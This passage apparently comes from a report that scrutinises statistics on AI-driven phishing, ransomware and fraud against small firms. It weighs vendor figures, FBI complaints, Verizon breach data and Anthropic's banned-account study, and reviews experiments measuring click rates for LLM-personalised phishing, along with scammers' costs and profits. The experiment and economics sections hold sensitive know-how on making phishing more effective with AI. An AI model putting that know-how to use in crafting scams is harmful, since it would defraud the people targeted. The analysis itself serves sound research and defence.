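KnowBe4 announced the 82.6% figure in 2025, using data from its email security product. The 2026 report gives the 85.8% figure in a chapter on how criminals use AI, but the chapter doesn't explain what makes an attack "AI driven" or how KnowBe4 could tell. It lists addressing the recipient by name and matching the company's branding among the techniques that AI makes possible on a large scale, though ordinary mailing software has long done both. It also discusses campaigns that send many slightly different emails, which KnowBe4 calls polymorphic, but a short program without any AI can vary a subject line or a link. If KnowBe4 counts such features as evidence of AI, its figure will include many attacks that didn't use AI.

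A detector with a high false-positive rate could also produce a number like this. If AI wrote 51% of the emails, and a detector caught 95% of those but wrongly flagged 70% of the rest, the reported share would be about 83%. KnowBe4's method may be far better, but it publishes no error rate, so readers can't rule this out.

KnowBe4's figures over time are also hard to reconcile. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* describes the 82.6% as an increase of 53.5% on the year before, which would put the previous winter's share at about 54%. The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) gives shares of 80% for 2024, 84% for 2025 and nearly 86% for the latest six months, and calls this a gradual, steady increase. If the share was still 54% in January and February 2024 and monthly volumes were similar, it must have averaged about 85% over the other ten months. Different definitions are a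 likelier explanation than a jump in the spring of 2024 followed by two years of almost no change. KnowBe4 counted emails in 2025 and attacks in 2026, while The Register writes of campaigns, and one campaign can contain thousands of emails.

Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) gives much lower figures. Hoxhunt trains employees to report suspicious emails, so its data covers phishing that got past a firm's filters and that someone then noticed. AI-generated emails made up between 1% and 4% of reported threats until December 2025, when they jumped to 56%. In autumn 2025, before the jump, KnowBe4 put AI's share at over 80%.

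Hoxhunt calls the jump from 4% to 56% in a month a fourteenfold increase, but that is the increase in AI-generated emails' share of the total. If reports of other threats stayed level, the number of AI-generated emails must have grown about thirtyfold. A few very large campaigns could explain that growth, and so could a change in how Hoxhunt classifies emails. The report's summary doesn't describe the detection method. The share fell to 40% in January, which suggests that a single month's figure is a poor guide to the typical share.

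Emails reported by employees are a useful base for measuring AI's share of the phishing a small firm faces, because they exclude spam that nobody sees, though they also miss the most convincing emails. If AI makes phishing harder to recognise, employees will report less of it and the measured share will be too low.

The 1,265% figure from the security company SlashNext measures growth in phishing emails, not the share written by AI. Research papers nonetheless cite it as evidence of AI's effect. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper on software that strings scammers along, cites an Infosecurity Magazine story headlined "Report links ChatGPT to 1265% rise in phishing emails". An increase of 1,265% means that for every 1,000 phishing emails before, there were 13,650 afterwards. AI could have written all of the additional 12,650 or none of them, because the rise would look the same if criminals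 had rented more servers, or if SlashNext had gained customers or improved its filter.

All these companies, including Barracuda, sell protection against phishing. But Hao and colleagues published their method at an academic conference, the Internet Measurement Conference, and their result for the most targeted kind of fraud was only 14%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless quote KnowBe4's 82.6% in the introduction to their academic paper, attributing it to an industry report, as a sign of how widely phishers have adopted AI.

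### Spam, phishing and growth

AI's share of spam, its share of phishing, and the rise in phishing since 2022 can be very different numbers for the same inbox. Suppose a firm received 50 phishing emails in 2022, none of them written by an LLM. In 2025 it received 1,000 spam emails, 500 of them AI-written, and 100 phishing emails, 20 of them AI-written. AI's share of spam is 50%, its share of phishing is 20%, and phishing has risen by 100%. Readers who see these figures in separate headlines might think the sources disagree.

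Spam is mostly unwanted bulk advertising. Some of it is fraudulent, but much of it only wastes time. Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, told Shein that AI-generated spam was no cause for concern as long as it remained text. He was more worried about attackers adopting cheap voice cloning. A headline that applies the 51% figure to malicious email instead of spam therefore makes the finding sound much more alarming.

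The public AI incident monitor of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry titled *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025). According to the entry, the researchers found that AI generates "over half of all spam and malicious emails". The summary is labelled "AI generated", and a notice on the page warns against treating the content as the OECD's official view, but someone who finds the entry through a search may miss both.

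Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* makes a similar mistake. Its headline is correct, but its first sentence attributes 51% of "all malicious and spam emails" to AI. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* also misstates the figure, describing 51% as "almost all of your junk mail". Barracuda itself overstated the result when it wrote that an LLM had probably written most of the email in the average spam folder, because it had studied only mail that its own filter caught. CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) was more careful, noting that the data came from a single source and concerned English-speaking countries.

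"Over half" may not hold even for the two kinds of mail in the study. If the 51% and 14% estimates are accurate, AI's combined share falls below half once business email compromise makes up more than about 3% of the total. If it made up a fifth, the combined share would be about 44%. Neither estimate covers password-stealing phishing, the kind of scam email KnowBe4 finds most often.

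## Crime complaints, breach records, insurance claims and banned accounts

Email scanners record what scammers send, but not how often firms lose money or data as a result. For that, researchers use four kinds of records: complaints to the authorities, investigators' files on data breaches, insurance claims, and accounts that AI companies have closed. Published figures disagree in large part because different people record the cases and decide whether AI played a part in them.

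### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI counts a case when someone files a complaint through its Internet Crime Complaint Center website. Analysts review complaints where they think it appropriate and record a crime type and an adjusted loss. A complaint only has to mention AI to get the "AI Related" label, so in effect the victim decides whether a case counts as AI-related.

In 2025 the center received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) had the AI label, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The proportion varies widely by type of crime.

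| Crime type | Complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI's share of complaints | AI's share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
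| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses that carry the AI label. Some of those victims saw a faked video of a celebrity or chatted with what they later took to be a bot. But a fraudster can also sell shares in a nonexistent AI company or promise profits from a nonexistent AI trading program. Victims of either scheme would mention AI in their complaints, so the label would apply even if the fraudster never used AI.

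Phishing and business email compromise rank near the bottom, although text detectors find a good deal of machine writing in both. Victims receive an ordinary-looking email or invoice and have no reason to mention AI. The 0.5% for business email compromise is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI helped, because it mostly reflects how rarely a defrauded firm has grounds to suspect AI.

The average loss was about $224,000 in the 135 complaints of business email compromise that mention AI, and about $122,000 in the rest. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, but firms that lose more are also more likely to pay for an investigation and so to find out that AI was used. The gap could also be chance, since one theft of about $14 million among the 135 would account for all of it.

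The FBI's commentary describes the $30 million total as losses to "BEC scams involving AI", which is looser than its definition, because the FBI knows only that the complaints mention AI. The AI complaints listed by crime type add up to only 13,496, so about 40% of complaints with the AI label don't appear under any type, compared with about 24% of all complaints. Some of the missing AI complaints could concern payment fraud on firms.

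The FBI breaks its figures down by state and by the complainant's age, but not by firm size. Its definition of business email compromise also includes individuals who regularly make wire transfers, so the total of 24,768 isn't a count of businesses. Britain's Report Fraud service and Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre also depend on victims' reports, and differences between national totals may reflect reporting habits as much as crime.

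### Losses that firms don't report

Small firms have little to gain from reporting most scams. An owner who spots a fake invoice has lost nothing, one who loses $600 may tell only the bank, and one who loses much more may not want customers to find out. The strongest reason to complain is the hope of recovering the money. An FBI team tries to freeze stolen funds, which works best when victims report quickly, so the complaints probably lean towards large, recent bank transfers.

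Unreported cases could easily outnumber reported ones. If only 1% of the 33.3 million small businesses in the United States (those under the official size limits) lost money to a scam in a year, that would be 333,000 firms, more than 13 times the number of business email compromise complaints.

The FBI recorded $32 million in losses from 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, or about $9,000 each. It calls its ransomware loss rate artificially low, partly because some organisations report no amount and the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company, 31% of ransomware victims paid and the median payment was $139,875. If the same share of the FBI's complainants had paid that sum, the ransoms alone would have come to about $157 million, nearly five times the recorded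 losses. The two groups of victims differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that even firms that complain leave out much of the damage.

The Consumer Federation of America, a US consumer group, estimates that the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 was $148.2 billion, over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion.

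The Federation's $148.2 billion total is 7.1 times the FBI's $20.9 billion, and its $80.7 billion estimate for cryptocurrency losses is also 7.1 times the FBI's. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million of AI-labelled losses by 7.1 gives the Federation's AI figure, $6.3 billion, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to everything. In that case, the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion, although beSpacific's summary calls it "another" sum. It also depends on the AI label, with all that label's weaknesses.

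Multiplying all complaints by the same number to correct for under-reporting doesn't change AI's share of them. Under-reporting distorts that share only if victims of AI scams report more or less often than other victims. Suppose 1,000 firms lose money to scams and AI played a part in 100 of the cases. If one in ten victims reports, whether or not AI was involved, AI's share of complaints is the true 10%. If victims of AI scams report twice as often as the others, perhaps because a cloned voice is more alarming than an email, there are 20 AI complaints and 90 others, so the share rises to 18%. If they report half as often, it falls to about 5%. Nobody has measured which of these reporting rates is closest for small firms.

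### Breach investigations

A breach usually enters Verizon's data because an outsider has investigated it. The report's web page lists police forces, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers among the contributors, along with Verizon's own investigators. Verizon's analysts also collect cases in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches.

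Breach investigators have far better evidence of how an intruder got in than a victim filling in a complaint form does. But Verizon sorts the actions in each case into malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental, with no category for AI. Adding one would be hard, because investigators can seldom tell from the files on a victim's server what software the attacker used to write them.

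Many scams on small firms also don't count as breaches, because a breach requires confirmation that an unauthorized person obtained data. If a bookkeeper pays a forged invoice and nobody has read the firm's files, there is no breach. So Verizon's figures are more useful for phishing that steals passwords than for payment fraud.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports separate results for small and medium-sized businesses, without giving a headcount limit. Of 7,152 breaches at such firms, 26% began with a software flaw, 13% with misused login details and 9% with phishing. Every attacker was an outsider, whereas 42% of breached firms in the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey blamed a malicious insider. Neither figure comes from a fair sample. Small firms that enter Verizon's data through a ransomware gang's activity are by definition victims of outsiders, and Verizon's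 contributors are unlikely to learn of a dishonest employee. Still, the gap between 42% and zero is another reason to distrust what the survey's respondents said about causes.

Phishing was the entry point for 16% of breaches across organisations of all sizes, the same as the year before, while text detectors found AI's share of malicious email rising over the same months. If AI had made phishing much more effective, phishing's share of breaches might have grown. The flat share is weak evidence that AI hasn't had this effect, because a share can stay flat while every kind of breach becomes more common, and filters may have improved as fast as the messages did. Verizon also began counting pretexting separately this year. In pretexting, which accounted for 6% of breaches, the attacker deceives the victim live with a false story, often by phone. Attacks by a gang that switched from email to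 phone calls would therefore no longer count as phishing.

IBM's annual study uses a much smaller sample. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes the 2026 edition, which covers 602 organisations in 17 industries that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Each breach exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, so a workshop with a few hundred customers could not have been included. IBM found that attackers used impersonation, including phishing by voice call and text message, in the most damaging cases. Impersonation by phone does not prove that AI was used, as the fraudulent call to Kenny Sumner showed. Even if investigators knew which of the 602 breaches involved AI and the sample were random, AI's estimated share would have a margin of error of up to four percentage points.

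### How 31% became a figure about AI

Verizon's most quoted finding in 2026 was that exploited software flaws had become the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. That is roughly 6,200 of about 20,000 breaches, a total that excludes those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. The figure doesn't measure AI use, because it includes any breach through an unpatched flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI.

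Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release of 19 May, combined the two subjects in one bullet point. It begins with the 31%, adds the words "in an AI world", and then states that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. The statement about AI is separate from the 31%, and the release gives no number for it, but a hurried reader could easily apply the 31% to both.

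At least two publishers ran headlines that presented Verizon's finding about exploited vulnerabilities as a finding about AI. *Verizon DBIR*, from the security news site Hackread, has the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". The article correctly reports that exploited flaws caused 31% of breaches, and attributes the speed of such attacks to AI. Three days after Verizon released the report, Thailand's official computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the mistake in the title of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

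Neither Verizon's press release nor its executive summary estimates the share of breaches in which attackers used AI. Verizon's evidence about AI comes from a separate set of accounts that Anthropic banned. Both datasets are anonymous, so readers can't match an account to a breach.

The rise from 20% to 31% may have causes other than AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix. Verizon collects data on big campaigns in bulk, which may have contributed, because one flaw in a popular product can add hundreds of victims at once. AI may have played a part in some of this, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures.

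### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) gave a still larger figure, attributing 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported the precise figure as 80.83% of recorded ransomware events. Two of the paper's authors worked at MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and two at Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk software.

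The paper had a large enough sample, with thousands of incidents, but it classified attacks by the gang responsible. Critics objected that it seemed to count a gang's attacks as AI-powered if the gang was believed to use AI for anything at all, and that it didn't explain the basis for that belief. Counting this way can greatly inflate AI's share. For example, if one gang carried out 60 of 100 attacks, and the only use of AI was a chatbot translating one of its ransom notes, AI's share would be 60% counted by gang but 1% counted by attack.

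The paper cited advisories from the US agency CISA as evidence, but none of them mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025) in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and his fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. The paper was dated 10 April 2025, and MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. The school announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

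At the other extreme, 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints to the FBI, or 0.4%, mentioned AI. That is no better as an estimate, because victims can't see how the gang wrote its software. The paper called an attack AI-driven based on the gang's reputation, and the complaints depend on what the victim knows, so neither shows directly whether the attack used AI.

The paper has been withdrawn, but the number is still in circulation because anyone who saved or quoted the paper can repeat it. A small firm that sees "80% of ransomware is AI-powered" in a sales pitch should ask for a source dated after October 2025.

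### Insurance claims

Unlike complaint centres and survey companies, insurers have a financial reason to check what victims report. Before repaying a stolen transfer, a claims handler will want the email, the bank record and often a forensic examination of the mailbox. Verizon's separate *2026 Breach Impact Study* uses such claims files to work out what breaches cost.

A fraud appears in claims data only if the firm has insurance for it, knows that it does, and lost more than the policy's deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears). About a fifth of respondents to the British government survey didn't know whether their firm had such insurance. Even a £500 deductible would rule out a payout for half the frauds that firms put a cost on. Claims data therefore reflect the more expensive frauds against better-organised firms.

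An insurance claims handler would normally have to decide whether the payment instruction was fraudulent and whether the policy covers that kind of loss. Whether a person or AI produced the instruction usually doesn't affect the payout, so the handler has little reason to find out. An insurer would have a reason if the policy had special terms for deepfakes, because the payout would then depend on whether AI was used. Until such terms are common, claims data can measure how much small firms lose to diverted payments much better than how many of the fraudsters used AI.

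An insurer could improve on this with little extra work. Claims handlers already ask how the fraudster made contact, and could also ask what evidence there is that they used AI. Dividing the AI-aided cases by the number of policies in force would give a rate of AI-aided fraud per insured firm, which no other record provides. The rate would still miss fraud in which a chatbot wrote the emails without leaving any trace.

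### Accounts that Anthropic banned

With a banned account, the use of AI is certain. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber attacks. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. They are a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because it had enough detail to tell what the users were trying to do.

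The researchers matched the methods described in a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. The median user had sought help with 16 techniques. The researchers also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the likely harm.

Verizon published an earlier cut of the same data, covering 11 months instead of 12, with a median of 15 techniques per account. Its web page for the report prints this as "15%", which makes the count look like a share of attacks. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a blog post by a security specialist, reports that the cut contains 793 accounts and that under 1% of them rated as high or critical risk. Guru and colleagues instead emphasise that the share rated medium risk or above rose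 from 33% in the first half of their year to 56% in the second. The two results are compatible, since most of the growth could be in the medium band. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Most of these people were trying to break into computers, and few resemble the invoice fraudsters who target small firms. Of the 832, 560 wanted help writing malicious software, and 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A scammer who only has a chatbot write letters from a fake supplier might break Anthropic's rules on fraud instead, and so wouldn't be in this set. Guru and colleagues report that help with phishing became 8.6% less common in the second half of the year. This is weak evidence about the total amount of AI-written phishing, because the drop could reflect a change in whom Anthropic caught or a move by phishers to other companies' models.

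The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, reports from Verizon's data that 44% of the attempts to gain entry that involved AI were related to phishing and 32% targeted software flaws. The 32% is a share of AI-involved attempts, and it is only coincidentally close to the 31% of breaches that began with a software flaw.

Readers can just as easily turn the 44% around and conclude that AI is behind 44% of phishing. The two shares have the same numerator and different denominators:

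44% = AI-assisted phishing attempts ÷ all AI-assisted attempts to gain entry

AI's share of phishing = AI-assisted phishing attempts ÷ all phishing attempts

Suppose the banned accounts contain 100 attempts to gain entry, 44 of them phishing. AI's share of phishing is 50% if criminals made 88 phishing attempts in total, but 1% if they made 4,400. We can't tell which total is right from the banned accounts, because they exclude phishers who didn't use AI. Counting more banned accounts would make the 44% figure more precise, but we still wouldn't know AI's share of phishing.

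The banned accounts are better evidence of what attackers want from a chatbot. Verizon compared the malicious software attackers requested with known malware, and in the median case 55 existing programs did the same job. Less than 2.5% of the requests involved techniques with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. It also warned that rapid progress in AI might already have made that judgement obsolete, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The accounts date from before the stronger models of mid-2026.

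## Experiments on whether AI makes scams more successful

Counts of how often scammers use AI don't show whether it helps them fool more people. Suppose a group of firms receives 1,000 scam emails, and recipients click the link in 4% of those written without AI. If AI wrote 800 of the emails but they work no better than the rest, there are 40 clicks, the same number as without AI. If AI wrote only 100 but recipients click the link in 10% of those, there are 46.

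Researchers send simulated scams made with and without AI to similar groups of people. They usually report the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. Because they fix the number of emails in advance, they can't measure any harm AI does by letting criminals send more.

### Personalised phishing at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security, 2026) reports the experiment with the most useful comparisons. Stefan Czybik and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to TU Braunschweig's 7,741 employees, who included researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers, as part of the university's compulsory security training.

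The researchers searched the web for each email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. They randomly chose 100 of these employees to receive emails tailored by a person, and another 600 to receive a generic email as a control group. The remaining 3,310 received emails tailored by an LLM. The 3,731 employees for whom they found no public information could only receive generic emails.

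Half of the generic group received a password-reset message that people had written for earlier training. The other half received an LLM-written invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
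| Personalised by an LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. These rates are shares of delivered emails, except for the 10.0%, which is a share of emails sent and would be 10.4% of delivered emails.

Using an LLM to write the generic email made no clear difference, since the gap between 3.7% and 4.1% could easily be chance. Hao and colleagues concluded from real scam emails that attackers mostly use LLMs to polish and reword their messages. If so, AI may do little to make the emails that reach an inbox more persuasive, although rewording could help more of them get there. The evidence is limited because the two generic emails also had different subjects.

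Personalised emails did much better, and those written by a person still did better than the LLM's. The person was a senior phishing researcher who had the same public information as the LLM, with five minutes to read it and two to write each email. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%, but even 17% is well above the LLM's rate.

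More public information about a recipient didn't make the LLM's emails more effective. The researchers divided recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the LLM had compiled on them. Click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. There was no sign in the control groups that people with long profiles were warier, since about 5.5% clicked on generic mail in both the short-profile and long-profile groups. Czybik and colleagues found that the LLM tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the person's actual work, but stuck closely to the few facts in short ones. An employee with two lines on a firm's website may therefore be as easy a target as someone with a long public career.

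*Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), a survey experiment, compares LLM-written phishing messages based on four levels of workplace detail. Participants knew the messages were simulated, so the experiment measures how convincing people find such messages, not whether they would click on one in a busy inbox.

A week before the emails began, staff received a warning about the training and instructions to delete anything suspicious, which probably reduced clicks. But the university's spam filter was set to let the emails through, so the click rates apply only to scams that get past a filter. The researchers used fairly small LLMs that they ran on their own hardware. ChatGPT compiled better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers, so a criminal using a commercial model from late 2026 might get a click rate above 10%.

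### Extra clicks per 1,000 emails

At the published rates, 1,000 generic emails produce about 39 clicks and 1,000 LLM-personalised emails about 100. Personalisation costs about $0.03 per email, so a scammer would pay about $30 for 61 more clicks, or roughly 50 cents each.

The figure of 61 is probably too high, because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Most people who received the generic emails had no public information linked to their address. They clicked less often (3.6%), and more of the emails sent to them failed to arrive, perhaps because some accounts were no longer in use.

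The 600-person control group allows a fairer comparison because people with public profiles were randomly assigned to receive generic or personalised emails. Of the 547 generic emails delivered to this group, 32 (5.9%) led to a click, compared with 10.4% of the LLM's personalised emails. That is about 45 extra clicks per 1,000 delivered emails, with a margin of error from about 23 to 68. LLM personalisation therefore came closer to doubling the click rate than to the tripling suggested by the published comparison.

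Some of the remaining gain may come from the subject of the emails. The LLM mostly wrote to university staff about conferences, seminars and research projects, while one of the generic emails closely resembled the phishing emails in earlier training. An invitation to a real-sounding conference might have worked better than a password reset email even without the recipient's details. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to send the same kind of invitation with and without the personal facts.

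Maroni (2026), an Italian master's thesis, also found that LLM-personalised emails had a substantially higher click rate than a generic one, even among technically aware people. The gain is therefore less likely to have been specific to Braunschweig.

### Why another experiment found 54%

A smaller American experiment produced much higher click rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Click rates were 12% for a control message, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and sometimes edited.

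The high rates are partly due to how the volunteers were recruited. Heiding and colleagues found them through flyers and university mailing lists, offered a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". People who sign up for a study's emails have a reason to open them, whereas the staff in Braunschweig had just been advised to delete anything odd. The volunteers had also stated their university and field of work, which helped the AI find the right person online.

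For the control message, the researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. They compared it with emails on research topics that suited people at universities. Much of the gap between 12% and 54% therefore comes from a good pretext, which a fraudster could also think up without AI.

The similarity between the click rates for AI and expert emails is also uncertain because the groups were small. The AI emails got 14 clicks from 26 people and the expert emails got 13 from 24, so the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also affected the result by changing how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those 11 emails, 72% clicked, compared with a calculated rate of about 38% for the other 13.

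The AI also had an advantage over the experts in this experiment because it tailored a separate email to each volunteer's projects and interests, while the experts wrote one email about a research collaboration for everyone. In Braunschweig, the human writer tailored every email and easily beat the LLM. The two results are compatible if AI with personal details does about as well as an expert without them.

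*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested phishing emails on 112 participants. Click rates were 19–28% for generic emails, 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 69–79% for emails that people designed using a set of psychological rules. AI seems to have caught up between the two studies, but partly because the human-designed emails did worse in the second, which used different participants and a different email.

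Small experiments like this can gain authority as others repeat their results. Chen and colleagues, citing industry reports, write that AI-enabled phishing "operations" had click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These numbers match those of Heiding and colleagues, so they probably come from the same experiment rather than from real attacks. The 12% figure for traditional campaigns may therefore rest on three clicks among 26 volunteers.

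Click rates also vary greatly for reasons unrelated to AI. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of 68,743 simulated phishing emails sent to 36 organisations over 45 months, found wide differences between sectors and between the stories used in the emails. Comparing groups within one experiment is reasonable, but comparing the 10% from Braunschweig with the 54% from the American volunteers makes little sense.

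Before either study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), by Bethany and colleagues, tested LLM-written phishing on a large scale. The emails appeared to come from inside the recipients' own organisation, a university where 9,129 people took part. According to Czybik and colleagues, the LLM's emails could match those written by people. Like the generic emails in Braunschweig, the LLM's emails didn't use facts about individual recipients.

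### What tailoring costs a scammer

If a person can still write better phishing emails than an LLM, AI mainly helps scammers by saving time. In Braunschweig, tailoring 100 emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes. The software compiled profiles and wrote emails for 4,010 people in about 50 hours of computing, at a cost of about $120. The cost includes web searches and renting one graphics processor, but not the time needed to build the system.

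Heiding and colleagues estimated whether the savings would make phishing pay. Their model of the income from one email is simple:

expected income = click rate × share of clicks that lead to money × money per success

The researchers assumed that each successful scam brings in $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they used one from legitimate online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks end in a sale. At a click rate of 54%, an AI-written email would then bring in about $1.72 and cost about five cents to produce and send.

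The hourly profit depends mostly on labour. The researchers valued the scammer's time at $2.25 an hour, the global average wage. A scammer who uses AI and spends one minute on each email makes about $98 an hour. An expert who spends 30 minutes on each email makes $1.20 an hour, although both kinds of email work equally well.

AI's advantage shrinks with the results from Braunschweig and the other assumptions unchanged. AI-written emails, with a 10% click rate, would earn a scammer about $14 an hour. Emails tailored by hand in seven minutes each, with a 24% click rate, would earn about $4 an hour. AI would still earn more, but by a factor of about three instead of about 80.

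Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the software cost $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. At their click rate, a scammer would need to target about 9,900 people to recover that cost, or about 70,000 at a 10% click rate. Criminals who buy ready-made tools, or have AI write the software, could break even much sooner.

A criminal would need many targets to justify building such a system, but once it exists, adding a small firm costs a few cents. Few criminals would have spent even seven minutes researching each of that firm's employees by hand. For most small firms, AI-tailored emails are therefore likely to replace generic spam rather than the skilled hand-written phishing that a bank's finance director might already receive. The relevant result for these firms is AI's gain over generic email, and its weaker performance against a human expert should not reassure them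 much.

### Results by company size

University staff differ from the employees of a small firm in many ways. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in companies by Weinz and colleagues (2025) as evidence of click rates above 30%, "particularly in smaller companies", but the experiment's detailed results are much less clear about the effect of company size.

Weinz and colleagues worked with three companies of different sizes, based mainly in Central Europe. In spring 2024, 36,699 employees received one of two simulated phishing emails. Some got a conventional message saying that their account was blocked and they had to set up multi-factor authentication. The others got an invitation to a staff survey, which ChatGPT had written using the company's LinkedIn posts, press releases and, where available, employer reviews. The table shows how many people visited the fake login page, as a share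 of emails sent.

| Company | Conventional email | AI-written survey invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 250 employees, hospitality | 2 of 21 (10%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| About 1,500 employees, finance | 12 of 567 (2%) | 125 of 589 (21%) |
| Over 30,000 employees, manufacturing | 936 of 17,751 (5%) | 499 of 17,753 (3%) |
| All three | 950 of 18,339 (5.2%) | 632 of 18,360 (3.4%) |

Weinz and colleagues count only the people who opened the email, which raises the click rates for the AI-written message to 67% in the smallest company, 31.5% in the middle one and 4.5% in the largest. The "above 30%" therefore describes a financial company with about 1,500 employees, which is not a small business, and a hospitality company where 12 people opened the email. Eight of those 12 clicked, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 39% to 86%.

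The smallest of the three companies would count as a small business in most American surveys but as medium-sized in Britain or the EU, and all three are much larger than a firm with eight employees.

The companies also differed in ways other than size. The smallest had never run a phishing simulation, and unlike the other two, its email system didn't mark messages from outside. Staff at the financial company probably had multi-factor authentication already, so the other email's demand to set it up made little sense to them, which makes the AI-written email look better by comparison. Employees at the multinational may have cared less about a survey on company matters than about a blocked account. Weinz and colleagues declined to test the difference between the two emails statistically because a voluntary survey is so different from an urgent account problem.

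Small firms may well be more vulnerable to this kind of email, since a story about the company is more likely to interest everyone in a small workforce than in a global one. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the smallest had enough public material for ChatGPT to write a plausible survey invitation, even though it had no page on the employer-review site.

### Phone calls and text messages

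Many scams on small firms arrive by phone, and people have less time to think during a call. According to Verizon's infographic *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026), simulated attacks through mobile channels such as voice and text had a median click rate 40% higher than those by email. This increase is relative, so if the median email simulation fooled 5% of people, the median one by phone or text would fool 7%.

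The figure compares phone scams with email scams, so it doesn't measure what AI voice cloning adds. Organisations that pay for simulated phone attacks may also differ from those that test only email, for example by having more staff who answer calls from strangers. The finding still supports taking phone scams as seriously as email scams.

To measure that, researchers would have to make the same request to similar employees in the boss's cloned voice, in the voice of a stranger claiming to be the boss, and perhaps in the voice of a human mimic. Testing whether people can tell recordings of real voices from cloned ones would answer a narrower question, because listeners know that some of the voices are fake and can concentrate on spotting them, while an accountant asked for an urgent transfer is thinking about the transfer. People who would fail the listening test might still refuse to pay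 because the request breaks the firm's rules, and people who would pass it might still pay a caller on a bad line.

### From a click to a loss

A firm usually loses no money from a clicked link alone. Someone there normally has to take further steps, such as entering a password or approving a payment, and the criminal has to get past any remaining checks.

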